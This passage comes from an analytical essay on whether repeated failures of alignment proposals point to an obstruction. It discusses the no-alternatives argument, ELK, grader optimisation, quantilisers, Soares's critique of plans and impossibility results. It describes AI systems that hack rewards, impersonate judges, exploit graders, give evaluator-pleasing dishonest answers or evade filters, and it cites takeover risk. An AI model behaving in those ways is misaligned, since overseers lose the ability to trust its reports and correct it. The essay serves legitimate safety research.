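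Six flaws of the same kind would be very strong evidence against coincidence if all five kinds were equally common. But if one kind makes up 60 percent of all flaws and the others 10 percent each, six independent flaws will all be of the same kind about once in 21 cases.

When alignment proposals keep failing in the same way, the cause could be an obstruction in the problem or an assumption the proposals share. Suppose coincidence, a shared assumption and an obstruction start out equally likely, and either of the last two would guarantee that the failures match. After six matching failures, coincidence is very unlikely, and the other two have a probability of about 50 percent each. The probability of an obstruction has risen from a third to about half, but an obstruction is still no more likely than a shared assumption. To distinguish the two, researchers need a proposal that drops the assumption.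 That proposal should also fail if there is an obstruction.

### The no alternatives argument

The closest formal treatment of this kind of reasoning comes from the philosophy of physics. Physicists sometimes trust a theory that they can't yet test, partly because years of effort have produced no rival. They were fairly sure of the Higgs particle for this reason from the mid-1980s, long before anyone detected it. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2015), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, asked whether failing to find a rival is really evidence for a theory. Their model has four variables:

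- **T** says whether the theory agrees with all past and future observations.
- **Y** is the number of alternatives that meet the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions.
- **F** says whether scientists have failed to find any of these alternatives.
- **D** is the difficulty of finding one, including limits on the scientists' cleverness and resources.

The number of alternatives affects both the theory's chance of being right and the scientists' chance of finding a rival, while difficulty affects only their chance of finding a rival. Dawid and colleagues assume that extra alternatives never make the theory more likely to be right and never make scientists more likely to fail in their search for a rival. From this they prove that failing to find a rival raises the probability of the theory.

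To see why, fix the difficulty. Let y_k be the probability that there are k alternatives, t_k the chance that the theory is right in that case, and f_k the chance that scientists find no rival. Then

P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = the sum, over all i < k, of y_i × y_k × (t_i − t_k) × (f_i − f_k).

Neither bracket can be negative, because i is the smaller number of alternatives. If both are positive for at least one pair with nonzero probability, the sum is positive and F is evidence for T. The result holds even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as this isn't certain.

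The theorem doesn't determine how much the probability rises. In a plain-language summary for Oxford University Press's blog, the three philosophers concede that the increase may "only be a tiny little bit". The main reason is that scientists also fail to find rivals to a theory when the problem is too hard for them, and their failure may support that explanation more than it supports the theory.

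We can adapt the model to alignment, though Dawid and colleagues don't do so themselves. Let Y be the number of workable solutions instead of the number of rival theories, and let F be the failure to find one. An obstruction then simply means that Y is zero, so there is no need for T. Difficulty causes as much trouble as before. Suppose that you aren't sure whether an independent try at a soluble problem has a 10 percent or a 1 percent chance of success, and consider the two equally likely. Twenty independent failures then have this effect:

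| Possibility | Before | After 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| No solution exists | 20% | 35% |
| A solution exists, and each try has a 10% chance | 40% | 8% |
| A solution exists, and each try has a 1% chance | 40% | 57% |

The failures have mostly ruled out the possibility that alignment is easy. Before them, a hard but solvable problem was twice as likely as an obstruction, and it is still considerably more likely.

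Dawid and colleagues also assume that difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives. That seems doubtful for alignment, since a problem with few solutions is usually harder to solve. Herzberg's *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proved a more general version of the theorem without this assumption, so the direction of the effect doesn't depend on it.

Van Basshuysen (2015) objects to the argument itself in *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, asking why a theory's probability should depend on how many rivals it has, given that scientists don't pick theories at random. This is a fair challenge to the original argument, but it doesn't carry over to alignment, where Y itself is in dispute.

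Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the formal model can't guarantee more than negligible support. Dawid (2021) replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the starting probabilities the argument needs are plausible in a successful research field. He had already accepted in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) that the argument isn't significant alone, because scientists may not have been diligent or clever enough to find the alternatives. He wants to combine it with a track record, because we have more reason to trust a theory without known rivals if earlier theories like it went on to make successful predictions.

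The equivalent for alignment would be a record of how often an apparent dead end turned out to be real. The cases described earlier are few and mixed. Christiano's objection to imitative generalization held up in a revised form, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a way round some obfuscated arguments. So it's hard to see how alignment's history could justify much confidence that an apparent dead end is real.

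The physicist Carlo Rovelli (2016) objects in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* that any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions, and that those assumptions may be wrong. String theorists say their theory has no alternatives, and supporters of a rival, loop quantum gravity, say the same of theirs. Each side is right under its own assumptions. Similarly, someone who infers an obstruction from failed alignment proposals should say which requirements those proposals were all meant to meet.

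### Which failures people hear about

The formula assumes that you would also have heard about any successes. Suppose someone gives you a list of proposals but would have left out any that worked. You would see only failures whether or not a solution exists, so the list gives you no reason to move from 20 percent.

People compiling lists of alignment proposals can easily overlook partial successes, though they are unlikely to overlook a complete solution. When a method works, people tend to stop calling it a proposal and treat it as ordinary engineering. Thaman's stricter test environments removed most of the exploits he measured, but they would look out of place in a list of attempts to solve alignment. Such lists can also omit predicted failures that didn't happen, and *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that some of the older worries don't apply to language models.

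There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers often have little incentive to publish negative results, so many failures may go unreported. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that only one met his standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent check of its central claim. He coded this small sample alone, as a pilot for a larger study. If independent checks on refutations are as rare, some proposals that people count as failures may not have failed.

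Failure is also easier to show than success, because a critic needs only one story in which a method fails, such as a thief putting a screen in front of a camera, while its inventor has to rule out every such story, including those nobody has thought of. A method could therefore work without anyone being able to tell. This means the *p* in the formula is the chance that a try works and that people recognise it. If one try in ten would work, but people would recognise only a tenth of those, *p* is 1 percent, and 20 failures raise the probability of an obstruction to 23 percent instead of 67 percent.

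A run of failures is also weaker evidence when critics describe the shared pattern broadly. In the example of six flaws and five kinds, suppose the description covers four of the five kinds. Six independent flaws will then all fit it about 26 percent of the time. "The AI pursues something other than what people want" covers nearly every failure in alignment, so finding it everywhere is very weak evidence of an obstruction. And critics tend to name a pattern after seeing the failures, which makes it even easier to find one that fits.

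### When two failures are the same

A stricter rule is to count two failures as the same only if they have the same cause and the same repair would remove both. The Alignment Research Center used a similar rule in its contest. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning entry had to handle all the published counterexamples, so that breaking it would require specifying something new about the test case.

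Under the rule, two of the entries count as one failure. One strategy penalised a reporter if it was easy to adapt for predicting human behaviour, and the other if it was easy to adapt to other predictors. A dishonest reporter can avoid both penalties if its workings are too scrambled for anyone to adapt it. Both strategies fail for the same reason, and a way to see through the scrambling would help with both.

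A third strategy penalised a reporter if its answers changed a lot when the predictor's internal state changed only a little. This fails because the predictor might store what it knows as sentences. Inserting the word "not" hardly changes a sentence but can completely change its meaning, so an honest reporter would be penalised too. The developers could again end up with a dishonest reporter, but for a separate reason that unscrambling wouldn't fix.

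ARC also had a borderline case. Its report had considered penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late, and some entrants proposed penalising the reporter for using too many of the predictor's results. Both ideas fail because it sometimes takes less information to work out what a person will believe than to work out what is true. ARC said the two failures were "not technically the same counterexample", although their structure was identical, and found it unclear whether such entries deserved a prize. Under the stricter rule they probably count as one failure, since any repair would have to deal with the same difference in the information needed.

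We can apply this rule even though nobody knows how to repair many of these failures. We suppose that one has been fixed and ask whether the other would remain, much as ARC supposed that debate worked and looked for what could still go wrong. For example, making AIXI's model of the world readable wouldn't help the agent that believes only in classical atoms, whose model was already readable, so these are two separate failures. But the AI that switches from heroin to cocaine and the one that moves on to an unlisted drug fail for the same reason, and fully understanding why the programmers objected would stop both.

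Even after we group failures like this, the right value of *n* depends on why the proposals share a cause. If their inventors all happened to make the same design choice, and that choice caused the failures, the proposals amount to roughly one try. But if the inventors made quite different choices and still ran into the same difficulty, the proposals were separate tries, and counting them as one would understate the evidence.

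## Whether shared designs or shared critics explain the recurrence

Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation with colleagues, thinks many alignment proposals share a design choice. In 2022 he argued that they all use a strong search for whatever a grader rates highly, and that no grader their designers could build would withstand that search. He regards this as a fault of the design, not part of the difficulty of alignment itself.

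In this design, an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them, for instance by predicting how many diamonds each plan will produce. Developers have to build a good grader and train the actor to want high grades. According to Turner, the harm comes from succeeding at the training, because an actor that wants only high grades doesn't care about diamonds and will look for the plans that the grader overrates most.

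Decision analysts call the underlying effect the optimizer's curse. If you estimate the value of several options and pick the highest, you will tend to pick one you overestimated, and this gets worse as you add options. A researcher choosing between three projects may pass over a good one because she was in a bad mood when she thought about it, but she won't lose much. A system that compares every possible plan will find the one its grader misjudges most badly. Discounting very high estimates helps only if the discounting rule has no large flaws, since the search would find those too.

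Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard. At first he would behave the same either way. But a son who cares about her judgement will eventually notice that she has a crush on the gym teacher and rates plans slightly higher if they involve spending time near the gym teacher. If he becomes vastly more intelligent than she is, he may find that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes his model of her return a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. A son who values hard work itself has no reason to look for such a trick.

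This can happen even if the grader doesn't exist. If an AI tried to find the plan that Albert Einstein would rate most highly after some thought, it would end up searching for ways to fool him. Turner's objection therefore covers AIs that seek their overseers' approval, even if the overseers have AI assistants, and AIs that aim at the verdict of an idealised human judge. It also covers an AI that picks plans by whether ARC's honest reporter would say the diamond is still in the room.

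Turner also noticed that simple goals don't seem to make the problem any easier. A grader for petting dogs or moving a single strawberry would be about as easy to exploit as a grader for human values. If the complexity of human values caused the problem, these goals should be much safer. A difficulty that stays the same whatever the goal suggests a cause in the design. It would also fit an obstruction in the alignment problem itself, if every way of directing a capable AI had the same difficulty.

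### Where an agent's values come from

Turner would prefer an agent that values diamonds directly, the way the second kind of son values hard work. It would still make plans and compare them, but it wouldn't try to find the plan with the highest score. Suppose the son's friends start talking about a computer game before school. He predicts he will daydream about it in his maths class, so he finds an excuse to leave them. Turner thinks people's values mostly work like this, which would mean that an intelligent agent doesn't have to be a grade-seeker.

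He also thinks such values can be slightly wrong without causing disaster. Someone obsessed with pink diamonds and someone obsessed with white ones would both fill the world with diamonds if they could, but an AI obsessed with evaluations of diamonds would not.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that graders carry this risk, but he asked how the mother would instil the right values. Her son might come to value challenging work instead, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Similarly, developers who reward an AI for making diamonds might sometimes reward it for pictures of diamonds by mistake. Or they might strengthen its liking for pretty, transparent rocks, and it would later fill the universe with quartz.

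Turner replied that an agent with imperfect values tries to avoid mistakes about what it values, while a grade-seeker looks for the grader's mistakes. Shah accepted that a careful and powerful agent with his own current values would probably do well, and doubted only that developers could reliably produce one. They disagreed partly because Turner was describing how a finished agent should think, while Shah was asking how anyone would train it.

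The experiments on reward hacking support Shah's concern. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained on maths problems learned to impersonate its judge because training reinforced whatever scored well, although nobody had built the model to compare plans by their predicted grades. An agent that doesn't compare plans this way can therefore still learn to exploit the grader that trained it. But it should learn only the exploits that worked during training, whereas a grade-seeker would keep looking for new ones after its release. Turner's proposal would remove a real danger without closing the evaluator gap.

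### Goals written by hand

Developers may already have dropped another assumption that many older proposals shared. Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), argued that people who worried about AI around 2015 usually imagined a system that would follow an exact goal to its logical extreme. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a building, and she is thrown out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called fairly realistic for fictional AI.

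Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 generally did what he meant, not what he literally said, and that it could judge which outcomes were good nearly as well as an ordinary person. He thought this made substantial progress on the value identification problem, which is to produce an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is. An AI could understand human values perfectly and still not provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent, but a language model will usually answer when asked.

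Barnett claimed that one part of the problem was easier than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had suggested. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment was easy. In his view, the complexity of human values shows only that an AI has to learn them, because programmers can't write them all down.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He had always thought the hard part was getting human values into the AI's preferences, and that the complexity of those values makes this harder because there is more to get right. Another commenter said that a short program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody would call this progress on alignment.

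Soares said that the hard part of specifying values was finding something that would still be good after a very powerful AI had optimised for it. An AI can know that you should call an ambulance when your friend is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, and still not know what would remain good under that much optimisation. Soares also estimated that the whole task of choosing a goal was less than 20 percent of the alignment problem.

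The passages that Barnett quotes support part of what each side says. MIRI's research agenda said that working out the intended goals isn't enough, and that developers must also build the system to pursue them. But Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". MIRI seems to have expected both parts to be hard. Rob Bensinger, who also worked there, has conceded that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become so good at language so early. Barnett wrote a year later that careless wording had caused people to misread his post.

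In this case, developers dropped an assumption and a failure mostly went away. Today's language models do misbehave, but they seldom carry a task to a harmful extreme because nobody told them when to stop. The other failures didn't go away. Connecting a powerful search to a language model's ratings of outcomes would create the kind of grader Turner warns about. Yudkowsky similarly told Barnett that any function that judges outcomes has to exist physically somewhere, and that if it is a person pressing a button, the AI could drug the person.

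Barnett expects overseers to stay in control, partly because evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. Turner doubts that this holds when the producer knows how the work will be judged and is trying to fool the judge. He was about 95 percent confident that developers wouldn't train a grader that was secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor.

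### Removing the suspected assumption

If a strong search against a grader causes the recurring failures, then methods without one should avoid them. Three kinds of method can serve as tests:

| Method | What improves | What remains | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited search (quantilisers) | The system rarely picks extreme ways to fool the grader | Flaws that are common among ordinary plans | Very rare, very good plans |
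| Imitation | The system doesn't hunt for loopholes | Human mistakes and ignorance | Most abilities beyond those of people |
| Prediction without action | The system has less reason to interfere with people | The difficulty of reading what it knows | Somebody else has to choose and act |

**Limited search.** Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser in 2016. Developers start with a base distribution of plans they consider fairly safe, such as those a person might come up with. A grader scores these plans, and the system picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* instead of taking the best one. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So if plans from the base distribution do an average amount of harm *c*, and none does negative harm, the quantiliser's plans do at most c/q on average, however bad the grader is.

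The vault example shows how much this can help. There, 1 in 1,000 sequences of actions really protected the diamond, while 1 in 100,000 produced a fake video that scored even higher. A quantiliser would get these results:

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance that the diamond is safe | Chance that the video is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 10% |
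| 1 in 100,000 | 0% | 100% |

Keeping the top 1 in 1,000 works very well, but the owners wouldn't know to choose that fraction because they see only the ratings, which keep rising as the fraction shrinks. Turner objects that nobody knows what base distribution and threshold to use, and that if the base distribution treats all plans equally, there may be no safe threshold.

The results are also much worse when good plans are rare. If only one sequence in a million really protected the diamond, a quantiliser would be at least ten times as likely to pick a fake as a real solution, whatever fraction it kept. And the plans people most want from a superhuman AI are probably ones almost nobody would think of. Small risks also add up, since a 1 percent chance of a fake on each use gives a 63 percent chance of at least one fake in 100 uses.

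A system trained to imitate a person has no reason to look for a higher-scoring alternative to what that person would do. If it copies an honest accountant, it won't look for tax loopholes that the accountant wouldn't use. An AI that copied a kind person would never plan to give people heroin, so its programmers would have nothing to patch.

But an imitator would copy people's ignorance too. If you ask it whether the diamond is safe, it will give the answer a person would have given, which makes it a human simulator. The evaluator gap remains, although a system that only copies a human operator isn't searching for ways to exploit it.

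Wyeth argues in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* that an AI has to learn by acting, which is also a reason to doubt that copying humans can make an AI capable enough. Developers of language models have reached much the same conclusion in practice. They first train a model to imitate human writing, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at its tasks, which again requires a grader.

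Wyeth accepts a brain scan as a crude solution in principle, and such a scan is imitation taken to its limit. If he is right, imitation is a possible route to alignment. But developers can't yet copy a person well enough, and weaker copies may be less useful than systems trained in other ways.

Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals of its own in the world. Wyeth considers this kind of system safer but much less useful.

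The vault example shows how the danger could come back. The vault's predictor only forecasts what the camera will show, so it is already roughly a pure predictor. The danger arises when the AI searches the forecasts for the actions that would earn the highest rating. The owners of a pure predictor could avoid that search by thinking up every plan themselves, but then they would lose most of the benefit of an AI that can find better plans.

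Accurate prediction also doesn't make a predictor's knowledge readable. AIXI could predict the webcam feed perfectly, and we could still have no idea how to find the diamonds in its model. This problem would remain even if no AI ever acted on a prediction.

Bengio and his colleagues have suggested using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. This would recover some usefulness, since the other AI could act. But the Scientist AI would then be a grader, and if developers trained the other AI to get its actions approved, that AI would search for the guardrail's mistakes.

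Wyeth also considers a compromise in which developers build agents whose thoughts they can read. He worries that a capable agent with bad goals would benefit from being hard to read, so small gaps in what developers can see would tend to grow. Developers who catch a bad thought can return to an earlier point in training and hope it doesn't recur. He calls this a softer version of training the agent against the mind-reading tool. Either method could leave developers with an agent whose remaining bad thoughts are hidden from them.

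These tests suggest that strong search explains much of the first pattern, in which forbidden behaviour returns in a nearby form, and why an AI would exploit its evaluators' mistakes. It doesn't explain why the evaluators are ignorant or why a goal can lose its object. The tests also leave open a limited obstruction. If every method that avoids strong search must be much less useful, no competitive method can do so. Nobody has shown that this loss of usefulness is unavoidable, and how much it matters depends on what developers want the AI to do.

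### One critic and 13 plans

Critics who share a theory could also make different proposals appear to fail alike. The clearest case is *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), in which Soares asked whether each plan would still work after the sharp left turn, the point at which he expects an AI's abilities to generalise but its alignment not to.

He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children, but much of what people can do now comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. People used their new abilities to invent birth control. Similarly, an AI might gain most of its abilities outside the training process, where developers couldn't correct its goals as it improved.

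The table lists the plans he discusses, counting the work by some MIRI-supported researchers as one:

| Plan | Soares's response | Does he object that abilities outrun alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful AI (Owen Cotton-Barratt) | Nobody knows how to make truthfulness last through the turn | Yes |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (Ryan Greenblatt, for ARC) | The reporter may stop understanding the AI's new concepts | Yes |
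| Separate narrow AI services (Eric Drexler) | They will be too weak, or one will contain the whole problem | No |
| A training method that makes AI both capable and aligned (Evan Hubinger) | The link between the two probably won't last | Yes |
| Careful training (Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) | This doesn't engage with the turn | Yes |
| A broad, easy target such as deferring to people | An easy target still doesn't keep the AI pointed at it | Yes |
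| Training on a perfect measure of value (Vivek Hebbar) | Many abilities will come from outside training | Yes |
| Natural abstractions (John Wentworth) | Exempt, because it addresses the problem | No |
| Interpretability (Neel Nanda) | Useful, but the tools must still work after the turn | Yes |
| Concept extrapolation (Stuart Armstrong) | Work on image classifiers doesn't seem to bear on the turn | Yes |
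| Political agreement (Andrew Critch) | Unlikely to happen, and it leaves the technical problem | No |
| Genetically enhanced researchers ("superbabies") | There probably isn't time | No |
| Theory by some MIRI-supported researchers | Exempt, but progress is too slow | No |

By this count, eight of the 13 plans receive the same objection. Soares, who groups them a little differently, says at least nine either assume the main problem away or try to avoid it.

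Soares exempts natural abstractions because Wentworth is trying to identify an AI's concepts in a way that would still work after its whole way of thinking had changed. Soares doesn't expect this to succeed, but he exempts it anyway because success would solve a large part of the problem. His review thus sorts plans mainly by what they aim at. Counting the eight plans as eight separate failures would misread him, since most of the objections depend on the sharp left turn and would weaken together if it didn't happen.

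Soares wrote most of the review as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and warned that he had probably misunderstood their proposals in important ways. He showed only a few of these conversations to those researchers. Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman saw theirs and asked him to quote their actual words instead.

Soares considers alignment a problem of ordinary difficulty, not an impossible one, and thinks hardly anyone is trying to solve it. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated plans as well aimed as the work on natural abstractions, he would start to think the odds were good. So although he finds the same failure almost everywhere, he attributes it mainly to what researchers choose to work on.

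### The researchers' replies

Several of the researchers said Soares had judged their work by an aim it didn't have. A Truthful AI co-author, apparently Cotton-Barratt, said the paper was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. He couldn't yet see clearly what the hard part was, and he feared that attacking it too early would produce work that missed the point. Someone from ARC said eliciting latent knowledge was meant to help developers judge an AI's actions, not to deal with the sharp left turn.

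Shah agreed that the plans he favoured hardly addressed Soares's scenario, but said this was because he thought the scenario unlikely. Ngo gave Soares's view a probability of roughly 20 percent. Both largely concede that the plans have something in common, but dispute whether it is a defect.

Christiano objected that the argument was too vague to evaluate. He wanted Soares to describe what an AI might be computing when its abilities grew rapidly, and why ARC's reporter would stop keeping up with it. ARC had tried to answer this itself by imagining several ways abilities could generalise. An AI might have an accurate causal model of the world, reason through longer chains of logic, or keep learning by trial and error after its release. Christiano thought some of these possibilities raised real problems, but he saw nothing that would clearly defeat the approach.

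He also denied that anyone had discovered the sharp left turn by studying a series of failed proposals. He said that existing proposals fail for more basic reasons that people can describe concretely, and that he knew of none that had overcome those problems and then failed because of a sharp left turn. If so, Soares's eight objections are predictions from his theory and can't also be evidence for it.

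Wentworth disagreed with this way of working. He said that researchers soon notice similar bottlenecks in plan after plan, and that it makes sense to set aside plans that don't address them even before anyone can define them exactly. He added that stating the problem properly may itself be the hard part. Christiano replied that he was asking for examples, not formal definitions, and that if a pattern is real, people should be able to point to it in a particular case. In a further comment, someone who appears to be Wentworth basically accepted this.

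Critics can also affect the record by leaving things out. One commenter under Soares's essay said he had built an agent that provably wouldn't try to kill everyone if one parameter was set high enough. He said it would still eventually match human intelligence. The proof assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers, and the agent would need an impractical amount of computation. Still, he was baffled that neither Soares's essay nor two other well-known lists mentioned it.

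In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, Wyeth similarly admits that theorists, including himself, may have been too quick to dismiss rewarding models for reasoning that looks good as well as for good results. This approach is very hard to study in theory, but that is not a strong reason to think it will fail.

### Failures found without the critics

Inventors found many of the failures in their own proposals. ARC wrote most of the stories of how its own reporters could fail, and Soares and his co-authors reported the faults in their own shutdown-button designs. People usually want their own ideas to work, so their criticism is better evidence than a rival's. The evidence isn't completely independent, because inventors and critics may share a theory of how AI will behave, and ARC was looking for any plausible story of failure.

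Evidence from running systems depends much less on anyone's theory. Eurisko's fleets exploited one loophole after another in the early 1980s, long before alignment research was a field. Cursor was trying to build a better coding tool when Composer learned to issue broken commands. Kenton and colleagues hoped debate would help their judge, but found that their trained critic was winning by writing at great length. Researchers do choose what to measure, and some set out to provoke these failures. But the fact that proposals share critics can't explain why forbidden behaviour returned in nearby forms or why models learned to exploit their judges.

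Shared critics could explain more of the concern that an agent's goals may no longer refer to anything once its model of the world changes. Most of the evidence for this failure comes from thought experiments, such as the agent that believes only in classical atoms. The closest thing to a working demonstration in Soares's review is a small test that Armstrong and Gorman's team built for image classifiers. In the training pictures, the expression on each face always matches a word written on it. When the classifier then sees a smiling face with "SAD" written across it, its training doesn't settle whether the labels referred to the face or the word.

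Armstrong thinks that an AI faces the same difficulty whenever its picture of the world becomes more detailed, and that experiments like this will show how to extend its goals correctly. If so, researchers can already study this failure in ordinary systems. Soares thinks that getting a classifier to ask about ambiguous pictures is useful but teaches researchers little about how to direct an AI after a sharp left turn. If he is right, the most important version of the failure hasn't happened yet, and there are still only arguments that it will.

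## What has been proved impossible, and under which assumptions

An argument that one method will fail can sometimes generalize to a proof that no method of its kind can work. If every method he could think of looked doomed, Christiano planned to try to combine his failure stories into a single story about why alignment is impossible. He also counted that as a success, because it would show which extra assumptions about the world a working method needs.

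Christiano compared his vague early stories to the beginnings of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about your secret and only gradually settled on exact definitions of security. He thought people working on theoretical problems surprisingly often either solve them or come to understand why they can't. In 2021 he didn't yet see any good reason to think alignment was impossible.

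That year he estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance that the search for a method meeting the worst-case standard would succeed. In November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The first estimate is about whether researchers can find such a method, while the second is about what will happen with the methods developers actually use. Someone could be certain that a solution exists and still expect a takeover before anybody finds it.

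To turn an informal account of failure into an impossibility theorem, someone has to define a class of methods, define success, and find a case that defeats every method in the class. The theorem covers only what fits those definitions.

### Honest answers

Friedl and colleagues did this for ARC's problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, using a causal influence diagram. In the diagram, circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for the score used in training. Arrows between facts show what causes what. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that whoever makes the decision can see that fact.

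In one example, an AI checks computer programs. Let Y be whether a program is correct. The AI reads the program and gives an answer, D, and a human engineer reaches a verdict, E. The AI scores 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. In training, the engineer can tell whether each program works, so an arrow runs from Y to E. That arrow is missing for programs with very subtle faults, where the engineer has to guess. No arrow runs directly from Y to the score in either case, because developers can reward an answer only for agreeing with a verdict.

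Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it reports what the AI considers most likely. An honest answer can be false because the AI lacks information, as when a football referee repeats a wrong offside call from linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. It can also be false because the AI has a bad model of the world, as when a referee overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes that his perfect linesmen have been bribed. Friedl and colleagues prove that for a capable enough agent with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to train for honesty, as long as somebody can recognise which answers are true.

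Friedl and colleagues' first impossibility theorem covers evaluators who make predictable mistakes. Suppose the engineer mislabels one program in 20 at random. The AI can't predict which one, so it does best by telling the truth, which earns a point 95 percent of the time. But if the engineer always approves programs that mishandle leap years, the AI earns a point for calling such a program correct and nothing for reporting the fault. An agent that always gets the highest expected score must then give the engineer's answer, even though it has detected the fault. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator, which extends ARC's term "human simulator" to evaluators who aren't people.

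The theorem applies to agents that behave optimally, which no real system does. An AI that was honest about leap years and matched the engineer on everything else would lose very few points, and training might end before correcting that difference. The theorem therefore shows which behavior training favors, but not how a real system will behave once trained.

In the second theorem, the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder programs. An agent that says what is true therefore earns the same score on every training case as one that says what the engineer will conclude. If the training method selects agents only by their training scores, it may produce the second agent, the evaluation simulator.

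This result depends largely on the definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. If a method is indifferent between an honest and a dishonest agent, it follows almost immediately that it may produce the dishonest one. The theorem doesn't give the probability of that outcome, so it would still hold if training produced the honest agent 999 times out of 1,000, a rate many developers would welcome.

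Both theorems assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so ontology identification doesn't arise. Dropping this assumption would probably make honest answers harder to get. The first theorem also assumes that the AI's answer doesn't affect the facts being asked about, which is true when the AI checks a program but not when it runs a vault. Neither theorem requires the AI to have goals, so both also cover systems like Bengio's Scientist AI if developers train those systems on this kind of feedback.

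The second theorem leaves developers several ways out:

- They could give feedback on how the AI works out its answers as well as on the answers themselves. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools for this.
- They could find a training method that favours honest agents, as ARC hoped to do by penalising computing time.
- They could stick to questions on which the evaluator is never wrong, such as whether a formal proof is valid.
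- They could accept some risk of a dishonest agent and try to measure it.

Economists have another way to get honest answers, by rewarding honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, your best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. This works because the auctioneer actually hands over the item. Friedl and colleagues set this approach aside because they want an AI that people can question without having to reward each honest answer.

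### Values behind behaviour

A similar difficulty arises when an AI tries to work out what people want by watching them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into behaviour, π, so that p(R) = π. The AI has to recover R from π. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as they can by assuming that the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation.

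Suppose a woman takes an umbrella whenever it rains. She may be planning sensibly to stay dry, trying to get wet but planning so badly that she always does the opposite of what would help, or acting on reflex with no goal at all. All three explanations fit everything she will ever do. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces exactly her behaviour, and an AI that acts on the wrong reward function could do nearly as much harm as possible by her real standards.

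Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Adding two minus signs to a program for "wants to stay dry, plans well" turns it into a program for "wants to get wet, plans terribly", so the two are about equally simple. The reflex explanation is among the simplest, because it needs little more than a description of what she does, which every correct explanation has to contain in some form.

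This shows that simplicity can't rule out the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that simplicity favours the absurd ones, because the sensible explanation is more complicated. One of their reasons is that human irrationality is full of arbitrary detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another reason is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes. Their argument for impossibility therefore rests partly on a record of failures, which they call "indicative — though not a proof".

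The solution is to add normative assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what mistakes they tend to make. People must already share some of these, because they judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Language models learn from text full of such judgements. The judgements are themselves a kind of behaviour, so someone still has to assume that they are roughly accurate, but that seems a fairly modest assumption.

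In both the engineer and umbrella examples, two explanations fit all the evidence but differ in what matters. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) turns this problem into a definition, under which tests can verify a hypothesis about a model's alignment only if no other hypothesis would produce exactly the same distribution of results. Looking inside a network might reveal which kind of reporter it contains, but even a perfect scan of the woman's brain wouldn't distinguish her wants from her mistakes, so somebody would still have to make normative assumptions.

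### Filters and certificates

Developers often surround a model with filters that block harmful requests and answers and need less computing power than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no filter with much less computing power than the model can tell certain harmful requests from innocent ones. They also describe a setting in which even a filter with more computing power than the model can't recognise harmful answers.

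Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their main proof are contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network through a flaw people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. Such cases are a good reason not to rely on filters alone, but they don't show that ordinary training produces models like the ones in the proof.

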